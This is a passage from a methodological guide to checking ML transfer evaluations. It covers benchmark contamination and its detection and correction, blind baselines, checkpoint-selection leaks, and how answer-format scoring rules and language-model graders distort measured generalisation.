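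The team then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. Accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.04%, no better than for models that had never seen the test set. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised the solutions and learned no mathematics from them. But these models were too small to solve MATH problems without memorising them, so a larger model might learn more from the same copies. Heavily contaminated models were also more sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut their scores by a factor of up to 40, but only halved those of lightly contaminated models.

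Near equivalents are harder to find, and they can raise scores on questions that have no duplicate. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3, including all of the data used after pretraining and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. For each test question, they retrieved the training texts with the most similar embeddings, then had a language model judge whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test question. By this definition, every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one near equivalent, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site.

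Some of the matches may be false, because the judge accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that people had labelled as different, and each test question had up to 500 candidates. A second, stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs. False matches matter less for MBPP, where about 40% of the closest candidates counted as duplicates. However, a search of the whole pretraining corpus would probably have found more matches.

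Developers' filters offer little protection. Most look for long runs of identical words. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the near equivalents they had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5%, and all together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Filtering also missed exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's RL data. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed this error.

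To measure the effect on scores, the team split each benchmark in half and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by a stronger model. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for MBPP and for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories:

| Benchmark and training | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark |
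|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, before training | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, near equivalents | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MBPP, before training | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, near equivalents | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the half without duplicates improved as much as the half with them, while scores on the related benchmark, a set of detective stories, barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization". Training on texts that merely had similar embeddings had little effect on the MuSR score, so a shared topic doesn't explain the gain. But the evidence that the gain is limited to MuSR is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective stories and could have improved without its score rising. On MBPP, training on near equivalents raised the score on the related benchmark by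 almost 12 points, which looks like ordinary learning. On ZebraLogic, near equivalents barely helped, and one version hurt performance.

The team also tested a realistic level of contamination. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are near equivalents of any given MBPP question, and added near equivalents of 125 MuSR questions to the training data at that rate for each question. For all three base models, accuracy on the other MuSR questions ended 10 to 11 points higher than after training on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that difference arose because training on clean data lowered accuracy.

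A transfer test can itself introduce leaked questions, as when a model trained on HotpotQA is tested on the reworded HotpotQA questions in MultimodalQA. A useful safeguard is to pair each held-out dataset with another that tests the same skill and on which the base model already scores well above chance. If only one of the two scores improves, the model may have learned patterns specific to one benchmark.

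### Looking for leaks in the base model

Few developers publish their training data, so researchers usually have to test the model for leaked questions. The simplest method is to give the model the beginning of a test question and see whether the model can finish it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem part of MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1-8B for 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, both models completed 0% of the problems. When given 80% of each problem, the Qwen model completed 5% of LiveMathBench, probably because the last few words of a question are often predictable.

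This method finds exact copies only. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, developed one that also responds to near equivalents and practice. If a dataset is new to a model, reading one example makes the next easier to predict, because the two share a style and structure. If the model already knows the dataset, the extra example adds little and can disrupt what it has memorised. The method, called CoDeC, has four steps:

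1. For each text x in the dataset, compute the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of x.
2. Put another text from the same dataset in front of x, and compute the average for the tokens of x again.
3. Subtract the average without the extra text from the average with it. Call the difference Δ(x).
4. Calculate the share of the N texts for which the difference is negative:

S = (1/N) Σ 1[Δ(xᵢ) < 0],

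where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the extra text makes 870 of 1,000 questions harder to predict, the score is 87%.

Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign of contamination, scores of 60 to 80% as ambiguous, and lower scores as no evidence of contamination. They tested the method on models whose training data is public. A dataset from the training data scored higher than an unseen one in 99.9% of comparisons, against 89.6% for the best of three older methods. This test was fairly easy because the training datasets were mostly parts of general collections such as Wikipedia and GitHub, while many of the unseen ones were benchmarks. In a second experiment, which is closer to the present problem, the team fine-tuned four models on various datasets, including the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. The score for the dataset used in training rose above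 90% each time.

A high score doesn't show what kind of contamination occurred. A model fine-tuned on part of MMLU also got a high score on MMLU questions it had never seen. A moderately high score isn't always a bad sign, since very varied datasets can reach 60% without any leak. Zawalski and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, ideally including one that is older than the dataset. The method requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, and it works only on text, so for an image dataset it can check the questions but not the pictures. It also fails on some models trained heavily for chat, such as GPT-OSS 20B, which scored above 99% on every dataset.

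### Correcting a contaminated score

Developers can go further and estimate what the score would have been without the leak. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that they deliberately add some test questions to the training data:

1. Before training, the developer picks test questions at random, adds them in known numbers of copies, and keeps others out.
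2. After training, the developer measures how predictable each question's text is to the model. The questions with a known history show how to convert this measurement into pᵢ, the probability that question i was in the training data.
3. Another language model helps to estimate cᵢ, the probability that the trained model would have answered question i correctly without having seen it.
4. The corrected score is the average, over all questions, of

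pᵢcᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not.

Suppose the model answers a question correctly, but there is a 90% chance that it saw the question in training. If it would have had a 40% chance of answering correctly without having seen the question, its answer counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 of a correct answer.

Wei and colleagues tested this on pairs of eight-billion-parameter models that differed only in whether their training data included test questions, so they could treat the clean model's score as the true score. They drew tests of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of them contaminated. The table gives the root mean square error in percentage points. The middle method needs only pᵢ and gives less weight to questions that the model has probably seen.

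| Contaminated questions | No correction | Less weight on likely copies | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy each | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard ones, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

Correction worked very well when contamination was heavy and random. When the leaked questions were easy, correction made the score less accurate, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway. When they were hard, a large error remained. The method could hardly detect questions with a single copy, although these distorted the score least.

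Estimating pᵢ took as few as 10 added questions, and estimates based on added Wikipedia passages worked about as well on new benchmarks. Estimating cᵢ took several hundred added questions. The experiments covered only exact copies. The main obstacle for a transfer test is that only the base model's developer can add questions to the pretraining data, so other researchers have to rely on detection.

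### What the comparison with the base model cancels

A transfer test compares the trained model with its own base model, and both have the same pretraining behind them. It is tempting to conclude that any leak cancels out. Let s₀ and s₁ be the scores that the model would get before and after training if there were no leak, and let l₀ and l₁ be the points that the leak adds to each. The transfer gain is then

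(s₁ − s₀) + (l₁ − l₀).

The leak cancels only if training leaves its effect unchanged.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, show that leaked test questions can raise a model's scores after further training, even when they had no clear effect before it. They continued the pretraining of four small models on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they mixed five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets into the first 2 billion. By the end, the contaminated and clean versions scored about the same. They then trained both versions on the benchmarks' official training questions, which contained no test questions. After SFT or RL, the contaminated version led by more than 2 points in all but one case, and by up to 4. Anyone comparing the contaminated version only with its base model would have attributed those points to the new training.

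The extra points from SFT appeared only on the leaked benchmark. With RL, the contaminated models also gained on related benchmarks, which Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret as more general learning. That interpretation is doubtful for mathematics because the related benchmark, GSMPlus, consists of edited GSM8K questions. The differences are also small, and the error estimates leave out the variation between training runs.

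Training can also weaken a model's memory of leaked answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that SFT on MATH's training problems made the test solutions more predictable for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set, and less predictable for models that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models got better at new problems while forgetting memorised ones. A transfer gain of zero could therefore hide progress. A leak can also leave too little room for improvement, since a base model that already recalls 95% of the answers can gain at most 5 points.

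Memorised answers may also explain why random rewards raise Qwen models' scores on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues tested this by generating new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining data. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily on these problems, and random rewards did not. This supports the leak as the explanation but doesn't prove it, because long arithmetic expressions are a different task from competition problems. A transfer test can guard against leaks by including at least one held-out dataset released after the base model.

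### Leaks through the researcher's own choices

Test questions can also influence the result without entering the training data. If a researcher saves ten checkpoints during training and reports the one with the best held-out score, that score will tend to be too high. With 500 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error of a score is about 2.2 points. If ten equally good checkpoints made independent errors, the best score would be about 3.4 points too high on average. Checkpoints from one run make many of the same errors, so the real inflation is smaller. But the base model's score is not selected this way, so all of the inflation is counted as transfer. Reporting the best of several prompts tried on the test set inflates the score in the same way.

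VQA-CP, in which Agrawal and colleagues re-divided an existing set of questions about photographs, has no official validation set. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) found that most methods used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The common answers in training are roughly the rare ones in the test, so these choices favoured models that reversed the answer frequencies they had learned. A program that ignored the picture and drew answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training for that type of question, beat the best published methods on some question types.

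Choosing settings on the test set does more damage here than with a random split, where the settings that suit the training data usually suit the test data too. On out-of-distribution data the best settings may be quite different, and choosing them on the test set reveals what kind of change to expect. Researchers should therefore choose checkpoints, like prompts, on development data only, and evaluate the same checkpoint on every test set. VQA-CP researchers commonly retrained a method on ordinary data before reporting its in-distribution score, so the published in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores came from different models.

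### Questions that need no evidence

A dataset can be free of leaks and still fail to test whether a model uses the evidence. *MMGist* (2026) reports that language models given only the question text scored 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. According to the paper, the wording or options sometimes make only one answer plausible, and some questions ask for facts the models learned in training.

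The blind baseline runs the same test with the evidence withheld, to measure how well a system scores without it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran it on six benchmarks with four leading models of late 2025. Without images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. That ratio overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that learned nothing from the text would score 25% on average by guessing. If it scored 35% with images, it would have kept 71% of its accuracy. Reporting the scores with and without images, along with the score expected from guessing, is more informative.

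The prompt also affects the blind baseline. GPT-5.1's accuracy was markedly lower when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the question as if the image were there. The blind run should therefore use the ordinary prompt. The researcher should also confirm that the images reach the model in the main test, because models often describe a missing image as if they had seen it, and a failed upload might go unnoticed.

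Repeating the blind run separates questions that a model can reliably answer from lucky guesses. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a blind model passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 all three times. If the model had a 50% chance on each attempt at about 77 of the tasks and always failed the rest, we would expect it to pass about 67 at least once and about 10 all three times. The actual count of 4 is lower than 10, so there is no sign of a group of tasks that it could reliably solve blind. Some datasets pass the check easily. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 1 and 9% without the image.

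For text and tables, the blind run withholds the passage or the table. A high score on Wikipedia questions in this run often means that the model already knows the facts, which is useful in practice but doesn't show that it can read the evidence. Another check is to change the evidence. If Hill Road's 171 pupils become 231, Hill Road becomes the larger school in 2025, and a model that still answers "Mill Lane" isn't using the table.

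One response is to remove the questions that a model can answer without the evidence. X-Reasoner, which trains a model on text and tests it on images, does this. The filtering should use a model other than the base model, because removing the questions that the base model answered correctly lowers its score on the rest, partly by chance, and makes the later gain look larger.

### Training on the test set to find its patterns

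An ordinary blind run shows what a model can already guess, but not what it could learn to guess. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measure the latter by cross-validation on the test set itself:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the parts, without the images.
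3. Score it on the remaining part.
4. Repeat this until each part has served once as the test, average the scores, and subtract the score of the same model without this training.

The model never trains on a question that it is about to answer, so any improvement comes from patterns that the questions share. These are the results, with scores that for multiple-choice questions give the average probability assigned to the correct option, in per cent:

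| Benchmark | Blind, before training | Blind, cross-validated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (photographs) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (general videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench gained most. Many of their questions were generated by programs from templates, and some answers are much more common than others. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, a book is the closer one in 60 of 64 cases. VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and MMStar look about equally safe in an ordinary blind test (25.5% and 24.2%), but cross-validation raised the VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and the MMStar score by 5.4.

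MMMU shows why both tests are necessary. Its questions share few patterns that Qwen2-7B could learn, yet GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from pretraining.

The gains are lower limits, because a stronger model might find more patterns. They also depend on how replies are scored and how the questions are split. On CV-Bench, counting replies without a clear option letter as wrong would raise the gain from 13.1 to about 18.4, because the untrained model often gave such replies. Splitting the questions at random can put questions about the same room in both the training and test parts, but keeping each room's questions together only lowered the VSI-Bench gain to 17.0.

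A model trained on HotpotQA isn't exposed to VSI-Bench's answers, so it can't learn from them that most counts are 2. It can learn such patterns when the source benchmark and the held-out dataset come from the same templates or the same kind of program. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions generated from VSI-Bench's templates for other rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Most of the apparent improvement in spatial understanding therefore didn't depend on the video. After the team removed the 54% of questions that were easiest to guess from answer statistics, the gains were 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 without it.

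A transfer test should therefore include blind runs both before and after training. Subtracting the blind gain from the full gain gives a cautious estimate of how much the model learned about using the evidence, here 1.6 points on the original questions. This estimate can be too low, because a model may learn both to guess an answer and to find it in the video, and the subtraction then leaves that question out.

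### Unanswerable questions that give themselves away

Some datasets include questions that the evidence can't answer, to test whether a model abstains. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested whether these questions can be identified from their wording alone. They fed the question and any options, without the image, into a vision-language model and trained a small classifier on its internal state to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The classifier's accuracy was 90.2% on MM-UPD, 68.7% on TUBench and 54.0% on UNK-VQA. A model could therefore do well on MM-UPD by learning the typical wording of unanswerable questions.

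The evidence alone can also reveal the answer. TUBench includes unanswerable table questions made by blanking out cells, and a classifier given only the image identified these with 99.7% accuracy. An image dataset therefore needs a run without the question as well as a run without the image. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark of questions about images, includes both. Without the question, the model still gets the options for multiple-choice items, so this run also shows whether the options alone point to the answer.

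He and Chen built their own dataset by discarding questions that such a classifier could sort, and the classifier scored 48.2% on the remaining questions. The filter used the same underlying model, which partly explains that score, so a different model might still find a pattern.

### The checks in order

Running the checks on the base model before any training uses the least compute. "Stop" means the researcher should repair or replace the held-out dataset before using it as evidence of transfer. The 80% limit for CoDeC comes from Zawalski and colleagues. The other limits are matters of judgement, and the researcher should set them before seeing any results.

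| When | Check | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Search the source benchmark for the held-out questions, by wording and by meaning | It contains copies or near equivalents that the researcher can't remove |
| Before training | Give the base model the first 60% of each question | It completes far more questions word for word than it does on a dataset newer than itself |
| Before training | Run CoDeC on the base model, using the question text | The score is above 80%, or far above that of comparable models |
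| Before training | Withhold the evidence, over several runs | The base model scores almost as well as it does with the evidence |
| Before training | Cross-validate a text-only model on the held-out questions | It gains a lot, and the source benchmark uses the same templates or question generator |
| Before training | Try to sort answerable from unanswerable questions by wording alone, then by evidence alone | Either works much better than always choosing the commoner kind |
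| Before the final test | Review how the researcher chose the checkpoint, prompt and scoring program | Any choice depended on scores from the final test |
| After training | Withhold the evidence again | The blind score rose by nearly as much as the full score |
| After training | Reword the questions, or change the numbers in the evidence and the answers to match | The gain disappears |

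## Scoring answers when each dataset expects a different form

Even if a held-out dataset passes all of these checks, a correct answer can still score zero. Most benchmarks use a program to compare the model's answer with a reference answer, and the form of the reference varies between benchmarks. VQAv2's answers are mostly one word, WebQA's are full sentences, and many of TAT-QA's are calculated numbers. A model trained on one benchmark learns that benchmark's answer style as well as how to find answers, and may keep using that style on other datasets.

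### The scoring rules

Suppose a question about the table of pupil numbers asks how many pupils Hill Road had in 2025, and the reference answer is "171". One model answers "171 pupils", which is correct. Another answers "164", the number for 2024.

Exact match gives 1 if the answer and the reference are identical and 0 otherwise. The program first normalises both, for example by ignoring capital letters and punctuation, but "171 pupils" still scores 0 if the reference is "171". *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that exact match can treat "Jan 1" and "01-01" as different answers, and that comparisons between systems can mislead when each normalises answers differently.

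Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For "171 pupils", P is 1/2 and R is 1, so F1 is 0.67. The sentence "Hill Road had 171 pupils in 2025" scores only 0.25, because six of its seven words aren't in the reference. Word overlap is also a poor guide to meaning. If the reference is "guilty", the answer "not guilty" scores 0.67 too.

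VQAv2 and VizWiz use an agreement score, which compares the model's answer with those of ten people. The official program averages the rule of full credit for three matching answers over the ten ways of leaving one person out, so n matching people earn

min(1, 0.3n),

which is 0.9 for three people and 1 for four or more. If all ten people wrote "171", the answer "171 pupils" scores 0.

*Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) describes a spelling-based score that researchers often use for questions about scanned documents. The program counts the single-character edits needed to turn the answer into the reference and divides by the length of the longer of the two. If the result is below 0.5, the score is 1 minus the result, and otherwise it is 0. A name with one misread letter can therefore still score well, but "177" also scores 0.67 when the reference is "171".

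Numeric tolerance accepts any number close enough to the reference. *ChartAgent* (2025) describes a 5% margin as standard for questions about charts, where the model has to estimate values from the height of a bar. That margin is too wide for tables, where it would accept the wrong answer "164" for 171, a difference of 4.1%. It is also too wide for years, since 5% of 2025 is about a century, so *ChartQAPro* (2025) requires years to match exactly. *AfriEconQA* (2026), a set of questions about World Bank reports, allows 1%. The margin can also change the measured gap between two systems. In *WirelessBench* (2026), a benchmark on wireless networks, reducing the margin to 0.1% lowered GPT-4o's score by 16.2 points and the score of the benchmark's own tool-using system by 5.6.

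A looser rule accepts any answer that contains the reference. If the reference is "171", it accepts "171 pupils" but also "either 164 or 171". If the program matches characters rather than whole words or numbers, it also accepts "20" when the reference is "2".

The last option is to give another language model the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and ask whether the system's answer is correct. *TableVista* (2026), a benchmark of table images, uses such a grader only for answers that fail exact match. It instructs the grader to allow added units but not to treat "20" as a match for "2".

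| Rule | "171 pupils" (correct) | "164" (wrong year) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Agreement score, if all ten people wrote "171" | 0 | 0 |
| Spelling score | 0 | 0 |
| 5% numeric tolerance | 1 if the program ignores the unit, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Answer contains the reference | 1 | 0 |
| Language-model grader, working as intended | 1 | 0 |

### How a difference in form looks like failed generalisation

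Let a be the share of questions a model answers correctly in substance, and f the share of those correct answers the scoring program accepts. If the program never accepts a wrong answer, the score is a × f. Training on a benchmark raises f on that benchmark's test questions, because the model learns the expected form, but it may not raise f anywhere else. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly on both datasets, with f at 0.95 on the training benchmark and 0.70 on the held-out dataset. It scores 57% on the first and 42% on the second. The 15-point difference looks like failed generalisation, although the model is equally good at both.

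Real differences in f can be much larger. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested eight general-purpose models on four reading datasets in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*. On HotpotQA, Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1% on exact match and Gemma 2 9B scored 56.4%. When a language model re-graded the answers that exact match had rejected, the scores rose to 84.6% and 88.7%. Nearly all of the original 49-point gap came from how the two models worded their answers.

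In Hao and colleagues' tests of search agents, the choice of scoring rule distorted comparisons with other model families much more than the measured effect of training. On HotpotQA, one of their training datasets, their seven-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 52.4% to 39.5% on exact match. When any answer containing the reference counted as correct, the two models scored 60.4% and 60.5%. On the held-out Bamboogle, their model and o4-mini both scored 46.4% on exact match, but o4-mini led by 64.0% to 50.4% under the looser rule. Reinforcement learning improved their model over the same model with search alone by 18.2 or 19.2 points on HotpotQA, depending on the rule, and by 19.2 points on Bamboogle under both rules.

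Training can drastically change the style of a model's answers. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) fine-tuned three small chat models on 9,600 question–answer pairs from each of two subject areas, with answers averaging about 30 tokens. Scores on four tests that require a written answer then fell by an average of 35 points. On MMLU, which was scored by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, the average fall was 0.4 points. The models had become terse. When asked for a letter to a friend, all in lower case, one wrote a single sentence that began with a capital. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, the scoring program could extract nothing from 45% of the answers, up from 6% before the training.

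The contrast with MMLU overstates how much the form of the answer matters, because MMLU mostly tests knowledge, while the other tests cover instruction-following, mathematics, reasoning and code. Shorter answers can also contain real errors. The median solution to a MATH-500 problem shrank from 242 words to 42, and a model that skips the working may get the wrong result. A lenient scoring program wouldn't fix these errors, because it only helps when the answer is correct but in the wrong form.

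### Agrawal and colleagues: four image datasets

In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) measured how much of the drop in scores between image datasets comes from differences in the form of the answers. Their models and scores are outdated, but their controls remain useful.

They took two models pretrained on captioned pictures, ViLBERT and ALBEF, trained each on VQAv2, GQA, Visual Genome or VizWiz, and tested it on all four. Each model came in two versions. The classifier picks its answer from a fixed list of common training answers, and the generator writes its answer word by word. These are the scores of the ALBEF generator, in per cent:

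| Tested on | Trained on VQAv2 | Trained on GQA | Trained on Visual Genome | Trained on VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 72.09 | 50.33 | 33.39 | 34.44 |
| GQA | 50.10 | 64.24 | 23.64 | 22.80 |
| Visual Genome | 39.20 | 22.79 | 44.55 | 9.13 |
| VizWiz | 19.81 | 12.50 | 12.25 | 47.14 |

In every row, the model trained on the dataset being tested did best, and the others trailed by at least 5.3 points. The same held for the other versions. The smallest gap was on Visual Genome, for the model trained on VQAv2. VizWiz was the hardest dataset to transfer to, because even the best model trained on another dataset trailed by 27 points.

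Training on VQAv2 transferred best to each of the other three datasets, even though GQA and Visual Genome each had about twice as many training questions. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that VQAv2 is the most varied of the four. The range of answers probably matters too. Visual Genome has no yes/no questions, so a model trained on it is unlikely to answer "yes" or "no" on VQAv2 or GQA. In VizWiz, 28% of the questions are unanswerable, and ViLBERT models trained on it answered "unanswerable" or "unsuitable" to 65% of Visual Genome's questions, all of which should have answers.

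### Answer ceilings and other controls

A classifier can't give an answer that isn't on its list, however well it understands the picture. This puts a ceiling on its score. If A is the list and sᵢ(a) is the score that answer a would earn on question i, the ceiling over N questions is

(1/N) Σᵢ max sᵢ(a), taking the best answer a in A for each question.

Agrawal and colleagues calculated it for every pair of datasets, in per cent:

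| Tested on | Answers from VQAv2 | Answers from GQA | Answers from Visual Genome | Answers from VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 92.9 | 73.5 | 52.7 | 79.4 |
| GQA | 96.7 | 99.9 | 62.4 | 82.5 |
| Visual Genome | 65.1 | 44.8 | 74.2 | 40.9 |
| VizWiz | 43.6 | 36.6 | 32.3 | 86.2 |

A classifier trained on VQAv2 could therefore score at most 43.6% on VizWiz, about half the ceiling of one trained on VizWiz. But every classifier scored at least 21.5 points below its ceiling, so missing answers can't be the whole explanation.

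As a second control, the team kept only the test questions whose answers were on both lists. On the remaining GQA questions, the ALBEF classifier trained on GQA scored 63.2%, and the one trained on VQAv2 scored 51.1%. The corresponding scores on VizWiz were 42.4% and 26.2%. Accuracy tended to drop more for answers that were rarer in the outside training data, but the correlation was moderate at best.

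Generators don't choose from a fixed list of answers, and ALBEF's generator usually lost less accuracy than its classifier when the dataset changed. Pretraining on captioned pictures helped in nearly all conditions, though least on VizWiz. Enlarging ALBEF's pretraining set from 4 to 14 million images added little, with a median gain of 0.6 points for the generator and 0.1 for the classifier.

Some failures were real errors on questions phrased differently from those in training. GQA's questions about animals mostly contain the word "animal", while Visual Genome's may just ask who is holding the frisbee. A classifier trained on GQA was 47 points less accurate on questions with the answer "dog" in Visual Genome than in GQA. In other cases the model was right but the scoring program rejected its wording, as with "table" for "on table" or "helmet" for "helmets".

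To find out how common such rejections were, the team paid people to judge the ViLBERT models' answers to 10,000 questions each from VQAv2, GQA and Visual Genome, and to 1,440 answerable ones from VizWiz. Five people saw each question with its picture and the model's answer. The answer counted as correct if at least four accepted it.

Human grading raised scores by up to 33.5 points. Scores usually rose more on held-out datasets than on the training benchmark's own questions, as expected if the datasets' answers differ in form. They also rose more for generators, whose wording varies more. The ViLBERT classifier usually scored higher than the generator with automatic scoring, but the generator scored higher on every test set with human grading. The models still did worse on held-out datasets, though the gap was smaller than with automatic scoring.

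Wording accounts for only part of the rise. When asked which device was on a table, one model said "laptop", but the reference was "cell phone". All five people accepted "laptop", so the reference had left out a second correct answer. The four-vote rule, however, made human grading strict, because it counted an answer as wrong when people split three to two, which happened on 32% of the questions. Human grading lowered the score for a few combinations, such as training and testing on VQAv2. The team traced some of these cases to doubtful references, such as "100" for the number of spots on an animal.

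### How far language-model graders agree with people

Few teams can pay five people to grade each answer, so language models now do much of this grading. Their grades agree with human judgements far better than word-matching scores do. Ho and colleagues had people label 1,288 answers and correlated the labels with the scores from each method. The average correlation was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for token F1 and 0.85 for the best grader, Qwen 2.5 72B. Only one person labelled each answer, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

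The grader needs the reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared graders on hard mathematics problems, using a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference. On science and general-knowledge questions, recent graders with the reference agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. When the strongest graders did not have the reference, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

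Results on tables and images are similar when each question has one clear answer:

- In *SciTaRC* (2026), on tables from scientific papers, the grader agreed with people on 97.6% of GPT-4o's answers and 95.5% of those from a much weaker model.
- In *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025), another table study, agreement was 96% on 100 answers.
- In *LENS* (2025), on images, the grader accepted 97.1% of the answers that people judged correct and rejected 96.1% of the others.

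People grading the same answers sometimes disagree. *CLEV* (2025) reports agreement above 98% for most models on four sets of short-answer questions, but 90% for DeepSeek's answers to TriviaQA.

Some of the evidence on images is less favourable. On samples from GQA and TextVQA, *CHIRP* (2025) found that neither model graders nor string matching consistently agreed better with people. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of text and image questions about local knowledge, the correlation between graders and people was only about 0.6 to 0.8 on single answers. It was mostly above 0.95 for whole systems on the text questions, so a grader can rank systems well while misjudging many individual answers.

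Partly correct answers are the hardest to grade. Ho and colleagues' grader had a correlation of 0.90 with human judgments on numbers but 0.35 on occupations, where it was too lenient. For a question about which profession two people shared, it accepted a list of five that included the reference answer, "actor". In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), the best grader agreed with people on 68.7% of answers when both labelled them correct, incomplete or incorrect, and on about 82% when incomplete answers counted as correct. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot for students, scored correctness from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4's scores averaged 1.44 and people's averaged 1.24, with agreement only slightly better than chance.

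Other graders are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tested legal questions, the grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers, often because they were correct but not specific enough, and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. People put the model's accuracy at 72.0%, and the grader put it at 62.1%. A grader can therefore agree with people on most answers and still underestimate accuracy by about ten points. In *ListQA* (2026), agreement was higher, at 92.8% on 3,313 list items, and the grader's scores were only slightly below people's.

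A grader may also ignore the reference answer when it conflicts with what the grader learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and told thirteen graders to judge by the references they were given. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than guessing. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so newer graders may largely avoid the problem. It matters most when a researcher changes a number in a Wikipedia table to check that the model being tested reads the table. A grader that has memorised the original number may then reject the right answer.

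### Fixing the rules before the test

The prompt should state the expected form, for example "a number without units", and should be the same for the base model and the trained model. Asking for the working first and the answer on a marked final line lets a model reason at length while the scoring program can still find the answer. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), every prompt asked for a specific final line, but after SFT on Greek text the model left it out of 24% of its answers. RL cut that to 2.5%. In three SFT runs that differed only in their random seed, the share was 10%, 41% and 3%, so researchers should report the share of answers missing the line for every run.

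Removing the options from multiple-choice questions is a less reliable way to give all datasets the same form. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL's score on a set of photograph questions fell from 86.8% to 30.3% when the options were removed, placing it below four models it had outscored with the options. Many questions have several reasonable answers without the options, and Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their questions for this and similar reasons.

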